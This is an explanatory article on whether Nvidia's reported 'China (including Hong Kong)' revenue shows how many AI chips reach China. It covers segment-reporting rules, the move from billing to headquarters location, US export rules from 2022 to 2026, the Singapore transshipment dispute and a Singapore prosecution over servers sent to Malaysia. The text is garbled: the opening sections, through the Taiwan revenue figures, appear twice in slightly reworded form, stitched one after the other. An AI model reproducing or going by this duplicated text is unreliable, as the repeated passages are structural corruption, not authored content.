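# Nvidia's regional revenue disclosures as evidence of chip flows to China

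## How Nvidia reports revenue by region

Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train and run most large AI models. Because its shares trade in the United States, it must publish detailed accounts every quarter, which split its revenue by region. One of the regions listed is "China (including Hong Kong)". Since 2022 the US government has restricted which of Nvidia's chips may go to China, and people trying to work out how many AI chips get there anyway have often started from the revenue reported for that region.

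Nvidia's reported China revenue is a natural starting point because direct counts of the chips are hard to find, whereas Nvidia publishes its figures on a schedule and faces legal penalties for misstating them. But the China figure is in dollars, covers everything Nvidia sells, and classifies sales by a fact about the customer instead of by where the goods went. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, it was $7.88 billion, about 8% of revenue. In the same quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) reported that shipments of Hopper data-centre products to China were less than 1% of its Data Center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. (Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H20 and the H200, the two models the US has at times licensed for China.) The company also described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing. These statements are compatible, but explaining why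 takes some accounting.

### The filings and the fiscal calendar

Nvidia files its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Its annual report, on Form 10-K, includes audited financial statements. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026. For each of the first three quarters of the year, the company files a shorter, unaudited report on Form 10-Q. Both reports include a table of revenue by region in the notes to the financial statements, where it is easy to miss. In the July 2026 10-Q, the table is in Note 13, below several tables on other matters.

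Nvidia first announces its results in a Form 8-K, which companies use to report significant events. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarises the 8-K of 17 November 2026, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October and forecast $130 billion for the next. The forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. The finance chief publishes a written commentary with the 8-K, and executives then take analysts' questions on an earnings call. Transcripts are available afterwards, such as Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), from the data company FactSet.

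The commentary and the call include remarks on China that appear in no table. In its November 2025 commentary, Nvidia called sales of the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the US export limits, "insignificant" for the quarter. The remark names a product, which the regional table never does, but it is vague. Against Data Center revenue of $51.2 billion, "insignificant" might mean tens of millions of dollars or a few hundred million. The "less than 1%" in the July 2026 filing is more useful because it sets an upper limit.

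Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, so most of fiscal 2026 fell in 2025. The quarters close in late April, July, October and January. Export rules can change partway through a quarter. The rule that stopped H20 sales came in April 2025, shortly before the quarter closed on April 27, so that quarter's figures cover many weeks of sales under the old rule and a few under the new one.

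A smaller problem is that reporting periods vary in length. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, so its last quarter has 14 instead of the usual 13. The $130 billion forecast for that quarter is 12% above the October quarter's revenue, but only about 4% higher per week. Comparisons of China revenue between that quarter and others should also use weekly averages.

### What the accounting standard requires

Nvidia splits its revenue by region because of ASC 280, *Segment Reporting*, a US accounting standard for public companies. The standard's main purpose, according to EY's *Segment reporting* (2026), is to let investors view a business "through the eyes of management". A company must therefore report results for the same segments that its top executive reviews. Nvidia has two, Compute & Networking and Graphics.

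In addition to segment reporting, ASC 280 requires "entity-wide" disclosures from a company regardless of how it is organised. These cover revenue by product or service, revenue by country, and dependence on major customers. The company must report revenue from its home country, from all foreign countries combined, and from each foreign country that is material. It can choose the basis for assigning revenue to countries, but must disclose that basis. Grant Thornton describes a similar disclosure duty under IFRS 8, the equivalent international standard.

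A company has less freedom over the amounts, which must come from the same accounting as the main financial statements, according to Deloitte's *5.2 Basis of Presentation for Entity-Wide Disclosures*. The regional lines should therefore add up to total revenue. A company can say that the split is impracticable, but Deloitte expects that to be rare in *5.6 Impracticability*. EY lists revenue from individual foreign countries among the subjects SEC staff frequently question companies about.

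There is no particular reason to doubt Nvidia's China revenue figure as a record of sales to customers, but it can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of the chips that reach China.

Up to the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by billing location, the address on the customer's invoice. Since the quarter that ended in October 2025, it has reported revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. In *Segment Information*, the note for the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia warned that the end customer and the shipping location might differ from the billing location. It gave Singapore as an example, since very little of the hardware billed there was delivered there. The 2026 version has the same warning, with "headquarters" in place of "billing".

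### One order, five places

These places can be far apart, as a hypothetical order shows. A Chinese internet company is equipping a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and orders servers from a manufacturer based in Taiwan. The manufacturer buys $100 million of GPUs from Nvidia. It asks Nvidia to send the invoice to its purchasing subsidiary in Singapore and the GPUs to its plant in Mexico, where workers build them into racks. The racks are then shipped to Johor. This example assumes that the US has granted any licence the sale needs.

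| Place | In this order | Effect on the regional table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing location | Singapore | Set the line until the quarter to July 2025 |
| Direct customer's headquarters location | Taiwan | Sets the line since the quarter to October 2025 |
| Shipping location | Mexico | None |
| End customer's home country | China | None |
| Data centre where the chips run | Malaysia | None |

Nvidia would have reported the $100 million under Singapore on the billing basis, but reports it under Taiwan on the headquarters basis. None of it appears as China revenue on either basis, although a Chinese company ends up with all of the chips.

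The error can also run in the other direction. If a Chinese server manufacturer is invoiced at its Shenzhen office for $100 million of chips and builds them into racks for a German carmaker's data centre in Bavaria, the China line rises by $100 million on both bases, although no chip runs in China or for a Chinese user. If an American manufacturer is invoiced in Hong Kong and supplies H20s to a data centre in Shanghai, the billing basis puts the sale under China, which happens to be correct, while the headquarters basis puts it under the United States.

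Nvidia's reported China revenue can therefore overstate or understate chip flows to China on either basis, and no fixed correction works because the mix of customers and purchasing arrangements changes from quarter to quarter.

US export law uses different geographic criteria. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent there, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. The Commerce Department restated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The guidance concerned cases much like the Johor order. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to obtain high-end processors. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traced the opening to May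 2025, when the department announced that it would not enforce a broader rule on worldwide chip exports, and reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the year since.

The newer regional table cannot settle that, although it also goes by headquarters. It uses the headquarters of the company that buys from Nvidia, while the licence requirement depends on the headquarters of the company that receives the chips and of its parent. When a Taiwanese manufacturer buys the chips and sells the finished servers, the table reflects the manufacturer's headquarters, not the server buyer's. The owner of a data centre may also rent its machines to a user in another country, in which case even the end customer's headquarters would not show who is using them.

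### Direct customers, indirect customers and the date of a sale

The manufacturer in these examples is what Nvidia calls a direct customer, a company that buys from Nvidia itself. The internet company is an indirect customer, which gets Nvidia's products through a direct one. In 2024 Nvidia's examples of direct customers were graphics board makers, distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators, and its examples of indirect customers included cloud companies. By July 2026 cloud companies and AI model developers were on both lists.

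Nvidia's revenue from the same cloud company can therefore appear under different countries. If the company buys GPUs from Nvidia, Nvidia attributes the revenue to the cloud company's home country, but if it buys finished servers, Nvidia attributes the revenue to the server manufacturer's home country. Switching from one to the other can move billions of dollars between lines of the table without changing where any chip ends up.

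Between the April and July quarters of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from customers based in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Total revenue grew by 18%. The April figures come from subtracting the July quarter from the half-year totals in Nvidia's filing. Taiwan's own demand for AI chips is very unlikely to have more than doubled in a quarter. A shift towards buying through Taiwanese manufacturers seems to me the most likely explanation, but Nvidia doesn't explain the change in its filing.

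## How Nvidia reports revenue by region

Nvidia, a US company, designs the graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train and run most large AI models. Because its shares trade in the United States, it must publish quarterly accounts, which split its revenue by region. One of those regions is "China (including Hong Kong)". The US government has restricted which Nvidia chips may go to China since 2022, and people estimating how many AI chips get there anyway have often started from the revenue reported for that region.

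Nvidia's reported China revenue is a natural place to start because direct counts of the chips are hard to come by, whereas Nvidia publishes its figures on a schedule, under legal penalties for misstatement. But the China line is in dollars, covers everything Nvidia sells, and classifies sales by a characteristic of the customer rather than by where the goods went. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, the line was $7.88 billion, about 8% of revenue. In the same quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) put its shipments of Hopper data-centre products to China at less than 1% of its Data Center revenue, which works out to under $0.9 billion. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H20 and the H200, the two models the US has at times licensed for China. The company also described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing. These statements are compatible, though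 explaining why takes some accounting.

### The filings and the fiscal calendar

Nvidia files its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Its annual report, on Form 10-K, includes audited financial statements. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026. For each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year, the company files a shorter, unaudited report on Form 10-Q. Both reports include the regional table in the notes to the financial statements. In the July 2026 10-Q, it is in Note 13, below several other tables.

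Nvidia first publishes its results in a Form 8-K, which companies use to announce significant events. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarises the 8-K of 17 November 2026, in which Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October and forecast $130 billion for the next. The forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. The finance chief publishes a written commentary with the 8-K, and executives then take analysts' questions on an earnings call. Transcripts are available afterwards, such as Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) from the data company FactSet.

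The commentary and the call include remarks on China that do not appear in any table. In its November 2025 commentary, Nvidia called sales of the H20, a chip it had designed to fall under the US export limits, "insignificant" for the quarter. The remark is useful because it refers to a specific product, which the regional table never does, but it is imprecise. With Data Center revenue at $51.2 billion, "insignificant" might mean tens of millions of dollars or a few hundred million. The "less than 1%" in the July 2026 filing is more precise because it sets an upper limit.

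Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, so most of fiscal 2026 fell in 2025. The quarters close in late April, July, October and January. Export rules can change partway through a quarter. The licence requirement for the H20 came in April 2025, and the quarter closed on 27 April, so that quarter's figures mix many weeks of sales under the old rule with a few under the new one.

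Differences in quarter length can also distort comparisons, though to a lesser extent. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, and its last quarter has 14 instead of the usual 13. The $130 billion forecast for that quarter is 12% above the October quarter's revenue, but only about 4% higher per week. Comparisons of China revenue that include the longer quarter should therefore use revenue per week.

### What the accounting standard requires

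Nvidia reports revenue by region because of ASC 280, *Segment Reporting*, a US accounting standard for public companies. Its main purpose, according to EY's *Segment reporting* (2026), is to let investors view a business "through the eyes of management", so a company must report results for the same segments that its top executive reviews. Nvidia has two segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics.

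In addition to segment reporting, ASC 280 requires "entity-wide" disclosures, which a company must make however it organises itself. They cover revenue by product or service, revenue by country, and dependence on major customers. For revenue by country, the company must report revenue from its home country, the total from all foreign countries, and a separate figure for each foreign country where revenue is material. The company chooses the basis for assigning revenue to countries, but it must disclose that basis. Grant Thornton describes a similar disclosure requirement under IFRS 8, the equivalent international standard.

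A company has less freedom over the amounts. Deloitte's *5.2 Basis of Presentation for Entity-Wide Disclosures* says they must come from the same accounting as the main financial statements, so the regional lines should add up to total revenue. A company can claim that the split is impracticable, but Deloitte's *5.6 Impracticability* says this should be rare. EY lists revenue from individual foreign countries among the topics SEC staff often question companies about.

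There is no particular reason to doubt Nvidia's China revenue figure as a description of its customers, but readers go wrong when they use it to infer where the chips end up.

Through the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by billing location, the place to which it addressed the customer's invoice. Since the quarter that ended in October 2025, it has reported revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. In *Segment Information*, the note for the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia warned that the end customer and the shipping location might differ from the billing location. It gave the example of Singapore, where it sent invoices for products that it shipped almost entirely to other places. The 2026 version has the same warning with "headquarters" in place of "billing".

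### One order, five places

These places can be far apart, as a hypothetical order shows. A Chinese internet company orders servers from a Taiwan-based manufacturer for a data centre it is fitting out in Johor, Malaysia. The manufacturer buys $100 million of GPUs from Nvidia. It asks Nvidia to send the invoice to its purchasing subsidiary in Singapore and the GPUs to its plant in Mexico, where workers build them into racks. The racks then go to Johor. The example assumes that the US has granted any licence the sale needs.

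| Place | In this order | Effect on the regional table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing location | Singapore | Set the line until the quarter to July 2025 |
| Direct customer's headquarters location | Taiwan | Sets the line since the quarter to October 2025 |
| Shipping location | Mexico | None |
| End customer's home country | China | None |
| Data centre where the chips run | Malaysia | None |

Nvidia would have reported the $100 million under Singapore on the billing basis, and reports it under Taiwan on the headquarters basis. Neither basis puts any of that revenue under China, although a Chinese company ends up with all of the chips.

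The regional figures can also overstate chip flows to China. If the server manufacturer is Chinese, receives the invoice at its Shenzhen office, and builds racks for a German carmaker's data centre in Bavaria, reported China revenue rises by $100 million on both bases, although no chip runs in China or for a Chinese user. The two bases can also disagree. If an American manufacturer receives its invoices in Hong Kong and supplies H20s to a data centre in Shanghai, the billing basis happens to put the sale correctly under China, but the headquarters basis puts it under the United States.

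The China revenue figure can therefore be too high or too low on either basis, and no fixed correction works because the mix of customers and their purchasing arrangements changes from quarter to quarter.

US export law applies a different geographic test. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent there, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. The Commerce Department restated this rule in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The guidance concerned cases much like the Johor order. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to obtain high-end processors. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traced the opening for such purchases to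 May 2025, when the department announced that it would not enforce a broader rule on worldwide chip exports, and reported that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the year since.

The newer regional table can't settle that question, even though it also goes by headquarters. It uses the headquarters of the company that buys from Nvidia, while the licence requirement depends on the company that receives the chips and on its parent. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys the chips and builds them into servers, its headquarters don't show who buys the servers. The owner of a data centre may also rent its machines to a user in another country, so even the end customer's headquarters would not show who is using the chips.

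### Direct customers, indirect customers and the date of a sale

The manufacturer in these examples is what Nvidia calls a direct customer, a company that buys from Nvidia. The internet company is an indirect customer, which gets Nvidia's products through a direct customer. In 2024, Nvidia's examples of direct customers were graphics board makers, distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators, and its examples of indirect customers included cloud companies. By July 2026, Nvidia listed cloud companies and AI model developers as examples of both.

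If a cloud company buys GPUs from Nvidia, Nvidia assigns the revenue to the cloud company's home country, but if it buys finished servers, Nvidia assigns the revenue to the server manufacturer's home country. A change in how cloud companies buy can therefore move billions of dollars from one line of the table to another, even if every chip ends up in the same place.

Between the April and July quarters of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from customers based in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Total revenue grew by 18%. The April figures come from subtracting the July quarter from the half-year totals in Nvidia's filing. Taiwan's own demand for AI chips is very unlikely to have more than doubled in a quarter. A shift towards buying through Taiwanese manufacturers seems likelier,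 though Nvidia doesn't explain the change in the filing.

Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate its indirect customers' share of revenue, but it doesn't publish these estimates by country. In its July 2026 filing, it estimated that one unnamed AI company had contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. For direct customers that account for 10% or more of revenue, Nvidia discloses percentages but not names.

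Nvidia books revenue when control of the product passes to the direct customer, usually around shipment or delivery. Payment and installation can both come much later. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January, partly because it had given some large buyers longer to pay. If control of a GPU passes to a server manufacturer on 24 July, the sale belongs to the July quarter even if the finished rack first runs in November. A rush of orders ahead of an export rule therefore shows up in revenue well before it adds computing capacity, and revenue includes chips still sitting in customers' warehouses. If a customer later resells a chip across a border, Nvidia's revenue does not change.

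### The missing cross-table

Even if the China line showed exactly what Nvidia had shipped to China, it would not isolate AI chips. Nvidia reports revenue by region and by product line in separate tables and never breaks down either figure by the other, which ASC 280 does not require. The China line combines data-centre chips, networking equipment, and the gaming and workstation GPUs that Nvidia could still ship to China in July 2026. Data Center revenue is a worldwide figure.

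Since both tables add up to the same total, simple arithmetic sets some limits. Call total revenue T, Data Center revenue D and the China line C. The overlap x, meaning Data Center revenue within the China line, must satisfy

max(0, C + D − T) ≤ x ≤ min(C, D).

In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia's revenue outside Data Center was $7.20 billion worldwide. Even if all of that came from customers based in China, it would be $0.68 billion less than the revenue Nvidia reported for China. At least $0.68 billion of the China revenue must therefore have come from Data Center, and all of it could have.

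| Quarter to | Basis | Total revenue | Data Center revenue | China line | Possible overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Billing | $35.08bn | $30.77bn | $5.42bn | $1.11bn to $5.42bn |
| July 2026 | Headquarters | $96.22bn | $89.02bn | $7.88bn | $0.68bn to $7.88bn |

The upper end of the July 2026 range is more than ten times the lower end, and even the lower end might include no AI chips, because Data Center revenue includes networking. In 2024 Nvidia still reported computing and networking revenue separately. Computing products brought in $27.64 billion in the October 2024 quarter, leaving $7.44 billion of other revenue. That was more than all the revenue it reported for China, so the lower limit for computing products alone was zero. By 2026 the table instead divided Data Center revenue between the largest cloud companies and all other customers, so it no longer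 provided the figures needed for this calculation.

Figures for longer periods can be less informative. In the first half of fiscal 2027, revenue outside Data Center ($13.57 billion) exceeded China revenue ($12.43 billion), so the half-year figures don't establish a minimum for data-centre sales to customers based in China, although the July quarter's figures do. In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion out of $115.8 billion, so China revenue would have to exceed the remaining $8.2 billion to prove any such sales.

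To narrow the range, analysts also need to consider the company's remarks, the prices of particular chips, and, most importantly, which products Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time.

### US export rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US export controls. Six changes to the rules matter most for Nvidia's China sales. The descriptions of the first four are based on Nvidia's July 2026 filing.

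- August 2022 (third quarter of fiscal 2023): the US required licences to export the A100 and H100, Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, to China. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions it had modified to stay under the limits.
- October 2023 (third quarter of fiscal 2024): new performance thresholds caught the A800 and H800 as well, along with some gaming cards. The licence requirement now also covered companies based outside China with a Chinese parent. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20.
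- April 2025 (first quarter of fiscal 2026): the US told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.
- August 2025 (third quarter of fiscal 2026): the US began to license some H20 sales to particular customers in China, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases and Nvidia could not sell its stock.
- January 2026 (fourth quarter of fiscal 2026): BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, a stronger chip, and moved to case-by-case review, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, among them sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there and safeguards against remote access. Nvidia dates the first H200 licences to February.
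- November 2026 (fourth quarter of fiscal 2027): a rule in force from the 19th extended licensing to advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The quarter in which it took effect runs until 31 January 2027.

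## Singapore's share of billed revenue

While Nvidia still reported revenue by billing location, people looking for evidence that chips had reached China despite these rules often pointed to Singapore. The city-state of about six million people accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024, more than anywhere except the United States.

| Quarter to | Billed to Singapore | Share of total | Billed to China | Total revenue |
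| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | $1.04bn | 8% | $2.74bn | $13.51bn |
| October 2023 | $2.70bn | 15% | $4.03bn | $18.12bn |
| April 2024 | $4.04bn | 16% | $2.49bn | $26.04bn |
| July 2024 | $5.62bn | 19% | $3.67bn | $30.04bn |
| October 2024 | $7.70bn | 22% | $5.42bn | $35.08bn |
| January 2025 | $6.3bn | 16% | $5.5bn | $39.33bn |
| April 2025 | $9.02bn | 20% | $5.52bn | $44.06bn |
| July 2025 | $10.16bn | 22% | $2.77bn | $46.74bn |

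Most of these figures come directly from Nvidia's quarterly reports, such as its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to April 2025. The regional figures for the quarter to January 2025 are the annual totals given by Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, minus Nvidia's nine-month totals.

Revenue billed to Singapore grew almost tenfold over the two years to July 2025, while Nvidia's total revenue grew about three and a half times. The rise began before that period. Tech Wire Asia put the Singapore figure at $562 million for the quarter to October 2022.

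Changes in billed revenue after the October 2023 rule on the A800 and H800 are weak evidence that orders moved from China to Singapore. Between the quarters ending in October 2023 and April 2024, revenue billed to China fell by $1.5 billion and revenue billed to Singapore rose by $1.3 billion. But revenue billed to the United States rose by $7.2 billion over the same period, because demand for AI chips was growing very fast. Between the July and October quarters of 2024, the China and Singapore figures both rose, by $1.7 billion and $2.1 billion.

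### The transshipment argument

The Singapore figure became a political issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI assistant developed at a fraction of the cost of US models. US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion. According to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), US investigators looked into whether DeepSeek had got round the export rules by buying advanced Nvidia chips from third parties in other countries, including Singapore.

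The argument about Singapore assumed a price of $25,000 per GPU, since Nvidia doesn't publish prices. At that price, $7.7 billion would buy about 308,000 GPUs, surely far more than Singapore could install every three months. On this reasoning, most of the chips must have gone somewhere else, most likely to China, because Chinese companies wanted them and the export rules gave those companies a reason to buy through a third country.

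The leaders of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, made a version of this argument in a letter of 29 January 2025. They cited the 22% share in a passage on countries that "pose a high risk of diversion". They wanted strict licensing requirements for places like Singapore unless they cracked down on transshipment to China. The letter also mentioned Nvidia's disclosure that most of the shipments went outside Singapore, but Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi don't seem to have taken it as an objection.

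Transshipment means that goods enter one country on their way to another. GPUs that Nvidia bills to Singapore but ships from Taiwan to Texas never pass through Singapore, so tighter checks at its port would not affect them. The billing figures include these orders as well as any that did pass through the port. Even if Singapore couldn't use 308,000 GPUs a quarter, that by itself is no reason to think they went to China.

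Some news reports blurred the same distinction. The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws* (2025) used the 22% figure to describe Singapore as "the biggest buyer of its chips after the US". Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) repeated the description almost two years later.

In April 2025, the committee published a report on DeepSeek, which it summarised in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee cited reporting that DeepSeek had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of them subject to export controls. According to Claims Journal (2025), the chip count came from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis.

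At $25,000 each, even 60,000 chips would have cost $1.5 billion, about 5% of the at least $28 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore between February 2023 and January 2025. The $28 billion excludes the quarter to January 2024. Nobody has shown that all 60,000 chips were billed to Singapore in those two years.

The committee's leaders also asked Nvidia for information on customers from 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, Claims Journal reported. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore, and asked who was ultimately using the chips. Unlike billing totals, the answers could help trace where the chips went.

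### How Nvidia and Singapore replied

Nvidia had published its main defence, that goods billed to Singapore mostly went elsewhere, before the dispute began. The warning appeared in the October 2024 report, which was the source of the 22% figure, and in the July report.

On 29 January 2025, the date of the committee's letter, an Nvidia spokesperson told reporters that the Singapore revenue "does not indicate diversion to China". According to The Star, the spokesperson said that the filings give "bill to" locations and that many customers use Singapore entities to buy products "destined for the US and the West". An invoice address is not evidence of diversion, but the reported statement includes no figure for how much of the revenue came from those customers.

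On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue (Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2025, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*). He said that large enterprises and the government were using most of these products in Singapore. He understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore had involved no physical shipments into the country.

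In later exchanges, which the ministry published in *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), the minister specified that the 1% figure covered the quarter in which Singapore's share was 22%. It is a share of Nvidia's worldwide revenue for that quarter, so the ceiling is $351 million, or 4.6% of the revenue billed to Singapore. At $25,000 per GPU, that is about 14,000 GPUs in three months. The minister attributed the figure to "our checks and the data that we have on hand" and gave no further detail.

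Nvidia gave a looser limit for the whole of fiscal 2025, putting shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of total revenue, according to Voronoi. That allows up to $2.6 billion, about 11% of the year's Singapore-billed revenue. The two limits are compatible, but neither measures the share of chips that went on to China.

Jamus Lim, a member of parliament, accepted in the same debate that companies could legitimately book revenue in Singapore with little activity there. But Lim worried that the large headline figure would still invite retaliation, and asked whether facilitating transshipment was in the national interest. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, replied that centralised billing was normal for a regional headquarters, and that the real question was whether companies were using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls.

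The government's figure partly answers that question. If almost none of the hardware entered Singapore, smugglers can't have moved a large part of it through the country. But the figure doesn't show where Nvidia sent the rest, or what its customers did with the hardware afterwards.

### Testing the 99% statement

Nvidia stated in its reports for the first two quarters of fiscal 2026 that over 99% of the "controlled" data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers.

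"Controlled" products are those that meet the characteristics of two entries on the US export control list, 3A090.a and 4A090.a. In the April 2025 report, Nvidia gave the A100, A800, H100, H200, H800, B100, B200, GB200, L4, L40S and RTX 6000 Ada as examples. The statement doesn't cover networking equipment, most gaming cards, or AI chips that don't meet the two entries.

Nvidia doesn't publish the amount of controlled compute revenue billed to Singapore, so the remaining 1% has no exact dollar value. It does have a ceiling. Call the unpublished amount K. It can't be more than all the revenue billed to Singapore, which was $10.156 billion in the July 2025 quarter. Revenue from controlled products ordered by customers based outside the United States was therefore less than

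0.01 × K ≤ 0.01 × $10.156 billion ≈ $102 million.

| Quarter to | Ceiling on the remaining 1% | GPUs at $25,000 each | GPUs at $40,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | $90m | 3,600 | 2,250 |
| July 2025 | $102m | 4,100 | 2,500 |

The prices are again assumptions, meant to cover a plausible range for the more powerful chips on the list. The L4 is much cheaper, so the same money could buy far more of them, each with much less computing power.

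The real amounts were probably lower. If the revenue billed to Singapore had the same product mix as Nvidia's total revenue, about 72% of it was for data-centre compute, and the July ceiling falls to $74 million. Nvidia's published totals aren't enough to confirm that mix. For the July quarter, the overlap formula gives a minimum of $4.5 billion in Data Center revenue billed to Singapore, but a minimum of zero for compute alone.

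If the statement is accurate, it limits how many H100s Chinese companies could have ordered directly from Nvidia through subsidiaries in Singapore. In the first half of fiscal 2026, those orders and the orders from all other customers based outside the United States could have covered at most about 7,700 GPUs at $25,000 each. That is enough for a useful computing cluster, but it is a small part of what the $19.2 billion billed to Singapore in those six months might have bought. The statement does not cover the October 2024 quarter, and Nvidia's report for that quarter had no equivalent.

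#### The H20

Nvidia did not include the H20 in its examples of controlled products. The list was not exhaustive, but Nvidia described the H20's licence requirement separately and said it was based on the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. The 99% statement therefore appears not to cover the H20, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers.

This could matter a good deal for the April 2025 quarter, in which Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect. Until then, a Chinese internet company could legally buy them through a Singapore subsidiary. Such a sale would have raised the Singapore figure and sent AI chips to China without smuggling or changing the 99% figure.

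The pseudonymous commentator kakashiii111 argued in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship* that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20s this way, partly on the grounds that only Chinese companies buy them. That premise was too strong, because in the July 2025 quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that was not subject to the restrictions, and none to customers based in China. The premise is more plausible for the quarters before the licence requirement, when Chinese companies could buy the chip freely. But Nvidia billed $5.52 billion to China in the April quarter, more than its $4.6 billion of H20 sales, so the regional table doesn't show that any H20s were billed to Singapore.

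On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress left the word "controlled" out of the 99% claim and applied it to all data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore, which would include revenue from H20s. Nvidia has not disclosed who the customer was in the $650 million sale or where it sent the invoice. If it billed the sale to Singapore and the customer was not American, Kress's statement would be false, because $650 million is about 6% of all the revenue billed to Singapore that quarter. The statement in the filing could still be true. I would rely on the filing, which includes a definition.

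#### What "US-based customer" leaves open

Nvidia doesn't specify in the note to the accounts whether the US-based customers are direct or end customers. Either way, where the customers are based doesn't establish where the chips are used.

Dell and Super Micro, two large server makers, are headquartered in the United States. If one of them buys H100s directly from Nvidia and is invoiced in Singapore, the order comes from a US-based customer. The server maker may then sell the machines to a company in Singapore, which may sell them to someone in Malaysia, but neither sale affects the 99% figure.

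If they are end customers instead, most are probably large cloud companies. Singapore's trade minister told parliament that most industry demand for advanced chips in Singapore came from US companies such as Meta, Amazon and Google. Chips that these companies own are much less likely to be smuggled, since the companies run them in their own data centres and have a lot to lose. But the data centres may be in any of dozens of countries, and the companies may rent the computing power to foreign users.

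Nvidia's 99% statement was about who placed the orders. A server that a US company sold in good faith, and a later owner smuggled into China, would still count towards the 99%. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S*, therefore went much too far in concluding from the statement that AI chips could not possibly go from Singapore to China. Zuhair was right that the Singapore figure includes gaming products and that centralised invoicing explains a lot of it.

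### The servers sent to Malaysia

Singapore prosecutors have since brought a case involving a similar chain of sales. The case began with an anonymous tip-off about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to companies based in Singapore, which then exported them to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The authorities thought the servers most likely contained items subject to US export controls. When the home affairs minister described the investigation in March 2025, the servers' final destination was unknown.

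Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February 2025, nine days after the trade minister's answer in parliament. Two were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a Singapore technology group. The third, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors charged Aperia's finance chief in April 2026. By then the police had investigated 22 people and companies (Singapore Police Force, 2026, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*).

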